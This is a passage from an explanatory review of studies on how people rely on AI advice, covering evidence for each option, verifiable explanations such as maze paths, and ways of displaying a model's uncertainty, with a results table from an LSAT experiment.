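Showing people evidence for every option made them much less likely to repeat the model's mistakes and only a little less likely to follow it when it was right. Hiding the prediction was not enough on its own, because people who saw the evidence without knowing which price it belonged to often ignored it and relied on what they already believed about houses. The group with evidence for every option did slightly better than the others on a score that also took confidence into account, and took no longer, at about 18 minutes for the whole task. Le and colleagues did not measure satisfaction, so their study can't show whether people would choose to use such a system.

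The design failed when the evidence was misleading. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Evidence for and against each option can show people that a model is unsure, but not that it is confident and wrong, because all the evidence comes from that model.

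### Accounts that people can check

A user who can check an answer herself doesn't have to trust the designer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people check whether the answer is correct. Its best example is a maze. If a system only reports that there is a way out, the user has to solve the maze herself, believe the system or ignore it. If the system draws the path, she can see in seconds whether it goes through a wall.

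They compare this with problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to check. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding such a colouring can take impractically long, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether people using the system did better than either the people or the system alone. They classified the explanations in five of the results as checkable, and in all five the combination did better. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three the system's recommendations and confidence scores had worked without any explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known, and the five tasks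 differed from the others in many ways. Four involved answering questions, and the fifth was the maze.

The maze experiments are a stronger test because the researchers themselves varied how much effort checking took. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. Suppose that 5% of a system's answers are wrong and that accepting a wrong one costs the user £20. Checking an answer saves her £1 on average, so it is worth a minute of her time but probably not ten.

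The results fitted this theory. With an easy maze, people who saw an explanation followed wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. As the mazes became harder, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong answers. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to read, and people followed fewer wrong answers when a correct decision earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes, which were also the kinds that had helped more.

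Most real decisions are harder to check than a path through a maze. According to Fok and Weld, knowing which features influenced a system's answer usually doesn't let anyone verify that answer. It can reveal a glaring fault, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. But a system may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, or right for a reason that looks silly. In the second case, a user who distrusts the answer may reject it or solve the problem from scratch, which saves her no time. Checking can also rule out one answer without establishing the right one, since a maze may have another way out even if the proposed path crosses a wall.

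A loan officer cannot check in advance whether an applicant will default. Fok and Weld use this to criticise the common definition of appropriate reliance as accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Two applicants with identical files may get the same prediction, yet one repays the loan and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed the system both times was right to do so in one case and wrong in the other, though he had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge whether he relied on whichever was more likely to be right, his own judgment or the system's, given what he knew.

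The applicant can't check the prediction, but she can still check facts about herself in the letter, such as the figure for her debts.

Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. This is convincing for the maze, because if the line leads to the exit, it doesn't matter how the system found it. But a letter that states the applicant's debts correctly would pass her check and still mislead her if the model had read a different figure.

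### Stating uncertainty

A system can also tell people how sure it is. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged more accurately whether answers were correct when the wording matched the model's confidence. Other ways of showing uncertainty have worked less well.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered each question, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately chose advice that was often wrong. A quarter of the participants saw plain advice. For the others, the researchers added a sentence reminding them to verify the information, highlighted the words the model was unsure of, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out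 from the reasoning.

For the LSAT questions, the table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The measures d′ and c are calculated from the published rates, and a higher c means people were more reluctant to follow advice of any kind.

| Type of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
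| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting made people follow less wrong advice, but they also seem to have followed less right advice. Most of its effect was on c. It worked like a persuasive explanation in reverse, making people more sceptical without making them much better at knowing when to be. The highlighted version also took longer to use, and people rated it lower than plain advice for accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them. With the jars, highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice completely and did not improve their overall judgement.

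The choice of what to highlight may be partly to blame. Bo and colleagues marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger colour below about 37%. But a model can give a word a low probability only because a synonym would also fit, and it can give a false number a high probability. Participants didn't know how the words had been chosen, so they couldn't allow for this.

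The reminder to verify did best on the LSAT questions, even though its wording was the same for right and wrong advice. It may have prompted people to check the reasoning, but the result may also have been luck. Bo and colleagues compared the balance between good and bad reliance 12 times across the two tasks and the three designs, and this was the only significant improvement (p = 0.04). They suspect that people would learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

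Removing the final answer made people less likely to follow wrong advice in both tasks, but they spent much longer on the advice. In the jar task, the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the question was nearly double that for plain advice. Many seem to have decided that doing a sum was too much trouble and kept their own estimate even when the advice would have improved it.

People were poor judges of how well they were doing. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. Plain advice led them to follow the most wrong answers, but they gave it the highest average ratings, so a company that chose among these four designs by asking its users would have kept it.
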